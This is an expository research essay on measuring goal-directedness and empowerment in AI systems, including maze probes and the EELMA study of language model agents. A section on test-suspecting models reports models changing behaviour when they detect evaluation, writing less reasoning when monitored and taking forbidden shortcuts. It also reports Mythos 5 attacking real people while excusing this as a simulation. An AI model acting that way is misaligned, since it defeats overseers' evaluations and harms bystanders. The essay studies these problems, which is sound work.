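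The scores depended on how a model's performance compared with what its subtask results predicted, not on performance alone. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very high because they built about as well as predicted. The GPT-4 models were nearly flawless when they only had to build, but they did no better than the others on the whole task, so they scored lower.

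Models might do worse on the whole task because the conversation is longer. To check, the researchers led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation at least as long as the original. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the steps themselves, although Gemini 1.5 Flash was sometimes an exception. Length therefore probably doesn't explain most of the shortfall. Another possible explanation is that deciding when to stop measuring and move on is itself an ability, which none of the subtasks tests. The researchers reply that the models nearly always had the right overall plan, although in three of the four tasks the models needed a hint that their first idea for arranging the blocks might not be the best. Gemini 1.5 Pro's remark also suggests that it had the right plan. It is still hard to tell whether a model that doesn't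 measure again when its plan calls for it is unmotivated or just bad at following its own plans.

The models ranked roughly the same on all four tasks, which is some evidence that the score reflects a stable property of a model. Two other tests gave similar rankings. In one, a tower of 15 blocks collapsed partway through, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Ranking the models by their willingness to rebuild gave the same order as before, except among the Gemini models. In the other, the model could stop taking readings at any time, and the researchers counted how many it took. This ranking also matched, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash, but only when they used the median count. Weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same measurement, which could be mistaken for persistence if readings were only counted.

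Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers in the Information Gathering task, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it performed well below the level its abilities predicted. If encouragement had eliminated this shortfall, it would have been much clearer that the cause was a lack of motivation.

The method assumes that a model tries harder on a short subtask than on a long task. A model that held back equally on both would appear to have little ability and to be using all of it. The method also considers only the goal stated in the prompt. Developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring early could be consistently pursuing brevity. Likewise, the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin would score poorly for reaching the coin,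 even though it was good at getting to the right-hand end. A low score is therefore evidence that a model pursues the assigned goal weakly, but the model may still be strongly pursuing another one.

### A language model in a maze

Arghal and colleagues face the same problem with GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that they tested on navigating square grids. The grids had sides of 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 cells and six densities of walls, from open floor to a maze without loops. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. In the smallest grids, 97.3% of its moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% in the largest. Wall density mattered even more, with the share of optimal moves falling from 100% on open floor to 66.6% in mazes.

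The researchers also covered the grid in fog that lifted only near the model. GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. The much stronger GPT-5.1 Thinking also backtracked needlessly and returned to known dead ends. The researchers dropped the fog version because they couldn't tell whether such mistakes came from a lack of ability or a lack of goal-directedness.

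One way to reduce the problem is to change the grid without changing its difficulty. The researchers reflected grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, flipped them along the diagonal, or swapped the start with the exit. Across 300 pairs of grids, none of these changes significantly affected the model's success rate or the quality of its moves. A system with a habit such as drifting to the right would have done much worse in some of the altered grids, just as dust in the corridor would keep moving right after the start and exit were swapped. The model's behaviour depended on where the exit was, as one would expect if it was trying to get there.

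When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the exit every time, but it was also drawn to keys that opened nothing. The researchers suggest that it had learnt in training to associate keys with progress in games. For the grid with two equally short paths, they don't report how often the model took the same path without the key, so part of the 67.3% may be a preference for that path. The attraction shows only faintly and inconsistently in the usual scores. The model reached the exit in 71.4% of runs with the key present and 75.5% without it, but slightly more of its moves were optimal with the key (76.0% against 74.3%).

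### What the model's activations add

If someone walks the wrong way to the station, it matters whether they have a bad map. Arghal and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a prompt, to try to find out what map the model was using. They trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to predict from the activations and a cell's coordinates whether the cell held the model, the exit, a wall or open floor.

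The probe was right for about 70% of cells. Its best guesses for the positions of the model and the exit were less than two squares off on average, even in the largest grids, but it recovered the walls poorly. A simpler, linear probe had an accuracy of only 39.1% on grids where the main probe reached 75.7%, so the information was present but not easy to read. Accuracy in recovering the map also dropped from 75% to 60% after the model had written out its reasoning.

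The researchers then checked the model's moves against the recovered maps. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right on the map. This share was as high as 88.4% in grids with few walls and 37.4% in mazes. This suggests that many errors came from a mistaken picture of the grid, and so would be evidence of poor perception rather than weak pursuit of the goal. Some of the matches must be chance, though, because on fairly open floor two of the four moves usually bring the walker closer to the exit, so even a slightly wrong map will make some errors look sensible. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the recovered map.

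A second probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. After the model had reasoned, the probe got the next move right 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before the reasoning, it got the next move right only 41.5% of the time, but it predicted longer sequences better than it did afterward. It got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a rather weak baseline here because routes often contain several moves in the same direction, but the result suggests that the activations contained a rough plan before the model had written anything.

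A network may contain information that it doesn't use. To test whether the model used the recovered maps and plans, the researchers replaced its activations with ones from a run in which the model or the exit was somewhere else. Replacing activations at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Replacing them at every layer always changed it, but that amounts to giving the model most of a different grid. The maps and plans therefore help explain the model's behaviour, but it isn't yet clear that they cause it.

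An earlier study, *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024), used activations to look for goal-directedness without naming any goal. It compares different ways of generating a policy. One picks a policy at random, another picks a random reward function and finds a nearly optimal policy for it, and a third does the same with rewards in only a few places, so that a good policy has to look further ahead. A policy's score is its probability under a more goal-directed method divided by its probability under a less goal-directed one. If a classifier trained on equal numbers of policies from both methods gives a policy an 80% chance of coming from the more goal-directed one, the score is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

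In small artificial worlds, the best clue to goal-directedness was whether a policy chose to stay put, which optimal policies seldom did. The corridor walker never stays put either, so it would look goal-directed on this measure even if it were dust. For language models, Xu and Rivera trained copies of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems, with each copy scored on one randomly chosen word fragment per text, on ten, or on all of them. They then trained a classifier to distinguish such models by their activations, and it also correctly ordered models trained on a different set of problems by how many fragments had been scored. The activations therefore carried some information about how the models were trained. But scoring a model on fewer word fragments doesn't obviously give it goals or make it plan further ahead, so the experiment is only weak evidence that activations reveal goal-directedness.

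### Models that suspect a test

All these experiments assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere, which is becoming harder to believe. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

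A model can consider that it might be being tested and still carry on as before. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 looked for cases in which the model changed what it did. Using tools that read the model's internal states, the company found that awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company said almost nothing about how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction.

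The evidence on direction is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2. The experiment added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, identifying the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. This cut the share of runs in which the model took a forbidden shortcut from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's share barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. The findings are very tentative, according to peralice, who chose this line because it seemed the most likely to show an effect.

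Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found nearly the opposite in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations during real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for substantially improved or worsened its results, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. At least for these models, their beliefs about the test's purpose seem to matter most.

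A model can also behave much worse while thinking that a situation is artificial. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, an earlier model called Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. Its belief in a simulation may therefore have been more of an excuse than a cause, and the researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, whatever the model concludes about simulations in its reasoning.

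Capability-conditioned goal-directedness is particularly easy for a model to distort because it compares two sets of test results, and the model could change either. The model in the table that estimates heights perfectly scores 0.50. If it suspected that someone was testing its abilities and deliberately made errors of 1.2 cm in the subtask, the predicted tower height would fall from 17 to 16.5 cm and its score would rise to 1. Its score would also rise if it worked harder on the full task because it thought someone was watching. In both cases, the score would be a poor guide to how hard the model works when it doesn't suspect a test.

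A measure that names no goal has the same problem if it is calculated from the same behaviour, even though it gives the model no target to guess. Suppose a model in the corridor heads for the right-hand end in ordinary use but wanders at random whenever it suspects a test. If it suspects this one, the test record will be a random walk, whether or not the formula applied to it includes the right-hand end. Leaving the goal out of the formula also doesn't hide the test from the model. Activations might reveal that the model suspects something, as they did in Anthropic's audit, but they are also recorded during the test and don't show what the model would have done outside it.

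Goal-free measures could still have a practical advantage. The method of Everitt and colleagues needs specially designed tasks and subtasks, which may look like tests. A formula that needs only states and actions could, in principle, be applied to records of ordinary work, which looks less like a test. Even then, monitoring may change a model's behavior. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less of their reasoning after being told they were monitored.

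## Empowerment: influence over future states

Empowerment is the best-known measure of agency that doesn't require specifying a goal. It is the maximum mutual information between a system's actions and its later states, over all probability distributions over those actions. Roughly, it measures how many different futures the system could reliably bring about. For example, a driver has more empowerment at a crossroads than in a tunnel, because more routes are available.

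### Actions as messages

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a quantity that any animal or robot could usefully increase, whatever its circumstances. Players of the board game Othello do better, other things being equal, when they have more moves available. Money likewise gives people more options, as high status does for chimpanzees. An agent with no particular task can therefore follow the rule "everything else being equal, keep your options open".

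Empowerment measures options using channel capacity, a concept from communication theory. A channel is anything that turns inputs into outputs with fixed probabilities, such as the loose wire between the light switch and the lamp. Its capacity is the most information that could get through with the best possible choice of inputs. For the lamp, the capacity is 0.28 bits and depends only on the wiring.

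Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later states:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(a; s′)

Here s is the current state, a is a sequence of n actions, p(a) is a way of choosing among such sequences, and s′ is the state after the last action. The original definition uses the agent's sensor reading as s′, so influence the agent cannot perceive doesn't count. In *Empowerment*, also from 2005, Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that you can make a particular neuron fire. If you never perceive the result, you will never know you have this control.

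When each action has a certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states, because the best way of choosing actions makes those states equally likely. If moves in the five-cell corridor never fail, two steps from the middle cell can end in any of the five cells, so two-step empowerment there is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. From the right-hand end, the nine possible sequences of two actions lead only to cells 3, 4 and 5, so it is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. These values are the same whether the walker drifts to the right, wanders at random or never moves, because the formula uses the policy that sends the most information instead of the walker's own.

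Classical empowerment is therefore a property of a body in its surroundings. In a survey also called *Empowerment* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani describe it as an agent's potential to change its future, whether or not the agent uses that potential. Calculating it for someone in the corridor requires knowing where the walls are and which moves are possible, but not what the person wants. A speck of dust has zero empowerment because it has no actions, so the measure does distinguish it from the walker, but this shows only that the walker can influence their future.

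A walker whose goal is the right-hand end also moves towards lower empowerment, from 2.32 bits in the middle to 1.58 bits on arrival. This is common, since achieving a goal often means giving up alternatives. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has far fewer choices of where to go on holiday. An auditor who took rising empowerment as the sign of a goal would miss goals like these.

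### Calculating the capacity

If actions can fail, counting the reachable states is not enough. Suppose that in the middle cell, left and right each go the wrong way one time in five, while stay always works. The standard way to find the capacity is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Blahut and Arimoto published separately in 1972. It starts with some mix of actions, such as a third each, and works out how distinctive the results of each action are:

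d(a) = Σ p(s′|a) log₂ [p(s′|a) / p(s′)]

The sum runs over all possible results, and p(s′) is the probability of a result under the current mix. Stay produces a result that neither other action can, so its d is 1.58 bits. Left and right are easy to confuse, so each has a d of 0.86 bits. The average, 1.10 bits, is the mutual information for this mix.

The algorithm then multiplies each action's probability by 2 to the power d(a) and rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Stay rises to 0.45, while left and right fall to 0.27 each. All three actions now have a d of 1.15 bits, so shifting probability between them gains nothing more, and the capacity is 1.15 bits, compared with 1.58 when moves never fail. Most channels take many rounds of this update. The first mix must give every action some probability, because multiplying zero leaves it at zero.

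The probabilities p(s′|a) must describe what the actions cause. Salge and colleagues explain that an experimenter should obtain them by deliberately varying the actions, because in a record of past behaviour a third factor may have influenced both the actions and the results. For example, a gust of wind could make a sailor pull a rope and also turn the boat.

The amount of computation is a bigger obstacle. The algorithm needs a probability for every result of every action sequence, and an agent with five actions has nearly ten million sequences of ten steps. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the enumeration by rewriting the mutual information as the entropy of the actions minus the uncertainty about them that remains after the result is known. They train a neural network to predict the actions from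 the starting state and the result, and use its errors in place of the remaining uncertainty. No network can predict better on average than the true probabilities, so this gives a lower bound on the mutual information. For instance, if a walker goes left or right with equal probability and never slips, the true value is 1 bit. A network that gives the correct action a probability of 0.9 yields 1 + log₂ 0.9 = 0.85 bits, and one that has learnt nothing and gives it a probability of 0.5 yields zero.

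Mohamed and Rezende report that agents behave the same way with this estimate as with the exact calculation, and that the method works directly from images. But a low estimate can mean either that the agent has little influence or that the network predicts poorly.

### Agents that maximise empowerment

An agent can use empowerment to choose its actions, most simply by taking the one that leads, on average, to the next state with the highest empowerment. The mix of actions that achieves the capacity is used only to calculate empowerment, and the agent doesn't follow it when acting. In one demonstration that Salge and colleagues describe, a motor controls a pendulum that starts hanging down. Without any reward, the motor swings the pendulum up, in several swings if necessary, and balances it upright. The same principle can steer a simulated bicycle.

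In a maze, empowerment tends to be highest in the cells closest to the rest of the maze, so an agent that maximises it heads for central places. It also approaches a box it can push. In one group simulation, each agent could sense only how many others were nearby in each direction. Empowerment was low both for an isolated agent, which sensed nothing it could influence, and for one in a dense crowd, which could not move. Selection for high empowerment produced clusters with an intricate structure. Maximisers also avoid dying, since a dead agent cannot affect anything and so has zero empowerment.

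A single formula produces all of this, and the results look lifelike. Salge and colleagues hypothesise that evolution has produced organisms that behave as if they were maximising their empowerment when they have no specific goal. They say the evidence is not yet conclusive.

The demonstrations show that an agent pursuing empowerment behaves in ways that look purposeful, but they don't show that a system with high empowerment is pursuing anything. An empty car parked on an open plain has no goals, yet the channel from its controls to its position has a large capacity, because its steering wheel and pedals could take it almost anywhere. The choice of demonstrations also affects how purposeful the behaviour looks. Salge and colleagues note that a human observer would assume the goal was an upright pendulum anyway. If somebody wanted the pendulum in a less flexible position, an empowerment maximiser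 would not seek it out, and in 2013 it was an open question how to build such goals in.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which more influence over future states doesn't help a person reach their goal. The person has one of four possible goals and three steps to reach it. An assistant can connect the person's controls either to the goals or to a board of seven switches unrelated to them. With the board, the person can flip any one switch or none at each step, which allows 8³ = 512 different histories and gives an empowerment of 9 bits. With the controls connected to the goals, the person can reach any of the four, but there are only 13 possible histories and the empowerment is 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore choose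 the board, even though it doesn't help the person reach any goal.

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, study AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward using unlimited computation, and a related agent that learns by predicting its own actions. As the learner approaches the optimal policy, a gap in their formula for variational empowerment closes. They conclude that such agents maximise empowerment, and that this can make them seek power even without an immediate gain in reward. This conclusion seems too strong, because closing the gap makes the estimate of empowerment more accurate but doesn't take the agent to states where it has more influence. An optimal agent that wants the end of the corridor will still go there. Even if the conclusion were right, it would only show that ideal reward-seekers have high empowerment, and other things,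 like the parked car, might have it too.

### Horizon, states and noise

Anyone who calculates empowerment has to decide how many steps to look ahead. In the corridor, this changes which cells come out best:

| Steps | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.32 | 2.00 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.00 |
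| 4 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 |

Only the two-step calculation picks out the middle. With four steps the walker can get from anywhere to anywhere, so its empowerment is the same everywhere. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after beings so powerful that no situation is better for them than any other. A short horizon leaves out anything further away, so an empowerment maximiser ignores a box it cannot reach in that many steps, and would ignore a cliff at the same distance.

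The choice of states matters just as much. Klyubin and colleagues placed an agent on an open grid with a box that it could push. When the agent's sensor registered only its own position, its five-step empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere. When the sensor also registered the box's position, empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, although the agent's abilities were the same. In the corridor, if we record only whether the walker is in cell 5, its two-step empowerment is 1 bit at that end, 1 bit in the middle and zero in cell 2, so the end is no longer worse than the middle. If we instead record every action taken, all nine sequences count as different results and empowerment is log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits in every cell. Something similar happens if we define the state of a language model agent as its whole transcript, because the transcript includes the agent's past actions, so anything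 the agent writes counts as influence over the future.

Researchers still have to make this choice by hand. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), for example, uses a "sensor" to select which parts of the state the agent is trying to control.

That work also adds noise to the observations, because without noise, empowerment in a system with continuous quantities could be infinite. Someone who could set a dial to any position and read it with perfect precision could store unlimited information in it. The researcher therefore has to assume some noise and usually a limit on the strength of the actions, and these assumptions can reverse the result. The pendulum has the most empowerment when upright if its motor is weak, but with a strong enough motor it may stay at the bottom, because the motor can push it wherever it needs to go from there.

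Rounding continuous values can also create false differences in empowerment. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that moves 0.2 units at a time along a line, while the observer rounds its position to the nearest whole number. The agent seems to have more influence at 1.5 than at 1.0, because a single step can change the rounded value at 1.5 but not at 1.0. If the observer distinguishes so many states that each appears only once in the data, every action seems to have a unique result, and the empowerment estimate reaches its maximum everywhere.

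### Effective empowerment

Classical empowerment ignores the policy, so it cannot say anything about the goals behind it. Effective empowerment, a term from Myers and colleagues, is the mutual information between actions and later states under the policy the system in fact follows:

I(a; s⁺ | s)

Here a is the current action and s⁺ is a state a random number of steps ahead. Myers and colleagues sum this quantity over the states the agent visits, giving less weight to later ones, while Song and colleagues average it. The quantity can be estimated from samples of what the system does, without trying other policies.

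Others sometimes blur the distinction. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, illustrate effective empowerment with two agents in locked rooms, and say that the agent with a key has more effective empowerment even if it chooses not to leave. By their own formula, that is true only of classical empowerment, because nothing outside the room contributes to an agent's effective empowerment if it never uses the key.

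Effective empowerment also has a ceiling, which follows from the way Mohamed and Rezende split up the mutual information:

I(a; s⁺ | s) = H(a | s) − H(a | s, s⁺) ≤ H(a | s)

The score cannot exceed the entropy of the action given the state, because that entropy is the observer's entire uncertainty about the action. When the walker takes one step from an interior cell of the corridor, its new position shows exactly which action it took, so the score equals that entropy. The table gives this score for three walkers in the middle cell, alongside their MEG (converted to bits) for the goal of moving right.

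| Walker | Effective empowerment | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses uniformly among left, stay and right | 1.58 | 0 |
| Right with probability 0.8, left with 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Always right | 0 | 1.58 |

The two measures rank the walkers in opposite orders. The walker that always heads for the right-hand end has zero effective empowerment, and the one that only wanders has the most. Looking further ahead doesn't help, because an action that never varies carries no information. Any system that follows a fixed rule with no randomness also has zero effective empowerment, however skilled or dangerous it is. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that an agent needs randomness to generate this kind of information, but the rational pursuit of a goal tends to remove that randomness.

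The middle row has another problem, because the walker on the ring also scores 0.72 bits although it never arrives anywhere. In the corridor, the score also depends on what we count as an action. Suppose the walker always tries to go right but slips one time in five. If we count the attempted direction as the action, it never varies and the score is zero. If we count the actual movement, the same record of positions scores 0.72 bits, and so does the dust.

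Other agents can also change an agent's score. Yang and colleagues simulated grids containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They trained the assistant to raise the user's effective empowerment. Depending on the conditions, the bystander's effective empowerment was lower in 27–96% of the grids than it would have been with a reference assistant, such as one acting at random. The bystander's policy was fixed, so its score fell without any change in how it pursued its goals.

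### Pooling behaviour over many goals

Researchers can avoid the zero score by giving the system many different goals and analysing all the runs together. Suppose we repeatedly place a walker in the middle of the corridor and toss a coin to decide which end to send it to. It always takes the shortest route there. Its behaviour in each run is completely determined, but an observer who sees all the runs without the instructions finds that it goes left half the time and right half the time. Its first move then carries 1 bit of information about where it will be later. Song and colleagues use randomly sampled goals in this way to get varied behaviour from language model agents, and leave the goals out of the formula. If the observer treated the instruction as part of the state, the score would return to zero.

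Ruiz-Serra and colleagues separate the information in such a pool into two parts. The first, which they call goal revelation, is how much an observer could learn about the assigned goal by watching what happens. The second is variation in the actions that the goal doesn't explain, such as hesitation or random exploration. For a walker that obeys perfectly, all the information is about the goal. Goal revelation cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of goals, or of the number of different behaviours they lead to. If a hundred goals produce only two behaviours, it is at most 1 bit.

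When it works, the pooled score measures the ability to steer to whatever is asked. A theorem by Myers and colleagues supports this reading. It assumes that goals are spread evenly over all the states, that every state is reachable, and that the agent chooses better actions more often according to the Boltzmann formula. Under these assumptions, with a long enough horizon, higher effective empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for the average reward. Because the guarantee concerns an average over goals, it is about general capability and doesn't show which of the goals, if any, the agent would pursue if left alone. A walker that ignored its instructions and always went right would score zero in the pool. An agent with a hidden goal may therefore look less empowered than an obedient one, which is the opposite of what an auditor needs.

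The score can also be high when the walker is not steering. If it tosses a coin before every step, its first move carries 1 bit about its next position, the same as for the obedient walker. But the coin-tosser's first move carries only 0.5 bits about its position after two steps and 0.22 bits after four, while the obedient walker's still carries 1 bit. This is a good reason to use distant states, but it doesn't rule out every walker that isn't steering. A third walker could toss a coin once, at the start, and keep going in that direction, which would give it 1 bit at every horizon even though it ignores its instructions.

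Goal revelation would expose this third walker, since its movements carry no information about its instruction. It would not expose a fourth that always goes to the opposite end from the one requested, because an observer could infer the instruction perfectly from its behaviour. In a similar example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, an interface delivers what the user wants 90% of the time, and a second version has the two outcomes swapped. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits for both versions, but the user never succeeds with the second. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which goal each agent was given and whether the agent reached it, which is information a goal-free measure was supposed not to need.

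## Empowerment estimated in language model agents

The main test of empowerment on trained AI systems comes from Song and colleagues, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Their method, EELMA (Estimating Empowerment of Language Model Agents), uses transcripts of an agent's behaviour to estimate its effective empowerment, the mutual information between its actions and its later states. They check whether agents with higher estimates do better at their tasks. They mostly present the estimate as a measure of capability that doesn't need a list of goals, but their project page, *EELMA* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), also lists a "practical control system for monitoring power-seeking behavior" among the expected results.

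### From transcripts to a number

From each recorded run, EELMA samples a state, the action the agent took there, and a state that followed a random number of steps later, all as text. A pretrained language model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and a small network compresses the list to 32 numbers. Two descriptions of the same grid square should therefore get similar numbers.

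The next step is contrastive learning, in which a network learns to match things that belong together. Given a state, the network has to pick out the future that really followed it from a batch of 256 candidates, and it does so by giving each candidate a score. The researchers also train a version of the score for which the network receives the action as well as the state. With enough data, and apart from a constant in each, the scores approach:

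without the action: log P(s⁺|s) − log P(s⁺)

with the action: log P(s⁺|s, a) − log P(s⁺)

Here P(s⁺) is how common the future state s⁺ is across the data. It cancels when we subtract the score without the action from the score with it, leaving log [P(s⁺|s, a) / P(s⁺|s)]. This measures how much more likely that future became once the agent chose its action. We average this difference over the data to estimate effective empowerment.

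Suppose a walker in the middle of the corridor heads for either end with equal probability, and the right end makes up a quarter of all the futures in the data. If we know only that the walker is in the middle, we give the right end a probability of one half. That is twice its usual frequency, so the score is 1 bit. If we also know that the walker has just stepped right, the right end is certain. That is four times its usual frequency, so the score is 2 bits. The action therefore contributes the difference, 1 bit.

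True mutual information is never negative, because knowing the action can't make predictions worse on average. But the estimate is the difference between two scores from networks trained on limited data, and it can fall below zero if the network has learnt less about states and actions together than about states alone. The two constants also cancel only approximately. The errors can go either way, because subtracting one lower bound from another doesn't produce a lower bound, although Song and colleagues describe the estimate as one. In one of their grids, the average estimate was 0.149 bits, above the true value of 0.134.

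### Two games with known answers

The researchers validated EELMA on two text games that are small enough for them to calculate effective empowerment by counting. In Gridworld, GPT-4o-mini moved around a 5-by-5 grid. Boxes either shut it in, left it a way through, or shut it in but could be pushed aside. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved four disks between three rods without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The agents had randomly chosen goals, such as reaching a particular square or arrangement of disks.

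EELMA ranked the states in nearly the same order as counting did, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. As expected, an agent that could only move between two squares had very little effective empowerment, and an agent that could push the boxes had more. In the Tower of Hanoi, states with the disks spread over several rods scored higher than states with all the disks on one rod, because spreading the disks allows more moves. Illegal moves, which change nothing in either game, scored lower than legal ones.

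To test how well the method handles varied wording, the researchers had a small language model rewrite every observation. In Gridworld, EELMA's average estimate rose only from 0.149 to 0.155 bits, while counting gave 0.011 bits. Counting fails here because almost every description is unique, so the data contain only one action for each apparent state.

In the Tower of Hanoi, however, rewriting reduced EELMA's estimate from 0.223 to 0.025 bits, when the true value was 0.295. Counting did slightly better, at 0.082. The rewriting may be partly to blame, as Song and colleagues suggest, because some of the new descriptions were garbled. One called disks 4, 3, 2 and 1 "quadruple", "third", "pair" and "first". Still, an estimate that is close to the true value on tidy text may be far from it on messy text, and in a large environment nobody can find the true value by counting to check.

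They also described empowerment to Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it to rate each state. Its ratings were 10 to 25 times too high, but this comparison doesn't mean much, because the prompt asked for a number from 0 to 10 while the true averages were well below 1 bit.

### Reasoning, memory and model size

Of the changes the researchers made to the agents, removing the instruction to reason step by step before each move had the largest effect. Effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, and rewards fell too. Letting the agent remember its last three steps raised effective empowerment in the Tower of Hanoi from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. Larger Qwen2.5 models scored higher than smaller ones, but the Gemma and Llama models showed no such trend.

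Harder games lowered the score. The researchers increased the number of boxes from four to seven and the number of disks from three to five, and compared effective empowerment with the classical maximum from the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. As the games grew, the agents fell further short of the maximum and earned lower rewards. The instructions stayed the same, so the simplest explanation, as with the mazes of Arghal and colleagues, is that the agents were less able to follow them in larger games.

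### Browsing the web

The more realistic test used WebArena, a set of working copies of websites on which agents carry out tasks such as finding the price range of a Canon photo printer. Song and colleagues used four sites: the code-hosting service GitLab, the forum Reddit, an online shop, and a shop's administration pages. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o3, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. Agents received less reward for completing a task the more steps they took. Effective empowerment correlated with this reward at 0.83 to 0.94 on three sites, but the relationship was flat on the online shop.

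These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. They can be reproduced from the paper's averages using only three points per site, one for each OpenAI model, and with three points a correlation has to exceed 0.99 to be statistically significant. They also depend on the penalty for slow success. Without it, the correlation falls to 0.19 on Reddit and 0.29 in Shopping Admin, and the table shows why.

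| Site | Success: GPT-4o-mini | Success: GPT-4o | Success: o3 | Bits: GPT-4o-mini | Bits: GPT-4o | Bits: o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 11.1% | 14.4% | 12.2% | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Reddit | 4.7% | 14.2% | 17.1% | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Shopping Admin | 9.3% | 14.8% | 17.0% | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Shopping | 15.5% | 12.8% | 15.0% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

o3 completed more tasks than GPT-4o on three of the four sites, but its effective empowerment was lower on all four. On Reddit, it completed more than three times as many tasks as GPT-4o-mini, but its effective empowerment was still slightly lower. The researchers note that o3 took more steps to succeed, which lowers its reward, but people who want to know what a model can achieve usually care more about whether it succeeds than how quickly. All the success rates are also very low compared with those of the best agents in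 late 2025, which completed about two-thirds of WebArena's tasks.

When the researchers pooled all 16 combinations of model and site, this time including Qwen2.5-32B, the rank correlation with reward was only 0.39. If the two quantities were unrelated, a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, would occur by chance about one time in seven.

The shop shows one way the measure can fail. Song and colleagues suggest that the agents there could already navigate the site well but had difficulty reasoning about prices. The way the tasks end probably makes the problem worse, because an agent finishes by issuing a stop command with its answer, and a wrong price leaves the website in the same state as the right one. Effective empowerment can't detect a difference that has no effect on later states, even if it matters to the user.

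Qwen2.5-32B failed differently on Reddit, leaving the copy of the site for outside pages in 43 of its 106 runs (40.6%), more than twice as often as any other model. This looks more like confusion than jailbreaking, which is the researchers' term for it. The model went to the real Reddit 130 times, to blank pages 49 times and to Reddit's help site 41 times. These pages are easy to distinguish from pages inside the copy, so an action that leads to one is very informative about the agent's later states. Leaving the site therefore raised the model's score while it failed its tasks.

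This is a false reading of capability, but it is partly a success for safety monitoring, which should detect an agent leaving its test environment. However, the score would rise in the same way whether the agent was lost or trying to escape.

### Customer service and varied mistakes

In Tau-bench, a customer service agent talks to a simulated customer and uses software tools to look up and change flight bookings or shop orders. Song and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 and found a rank correlation of 0.71 between effective empowerment and reward when they pooled the airline and retail tasks. The larger models scored higher in the airline tasks, as expected, but lower in the retail tasks.

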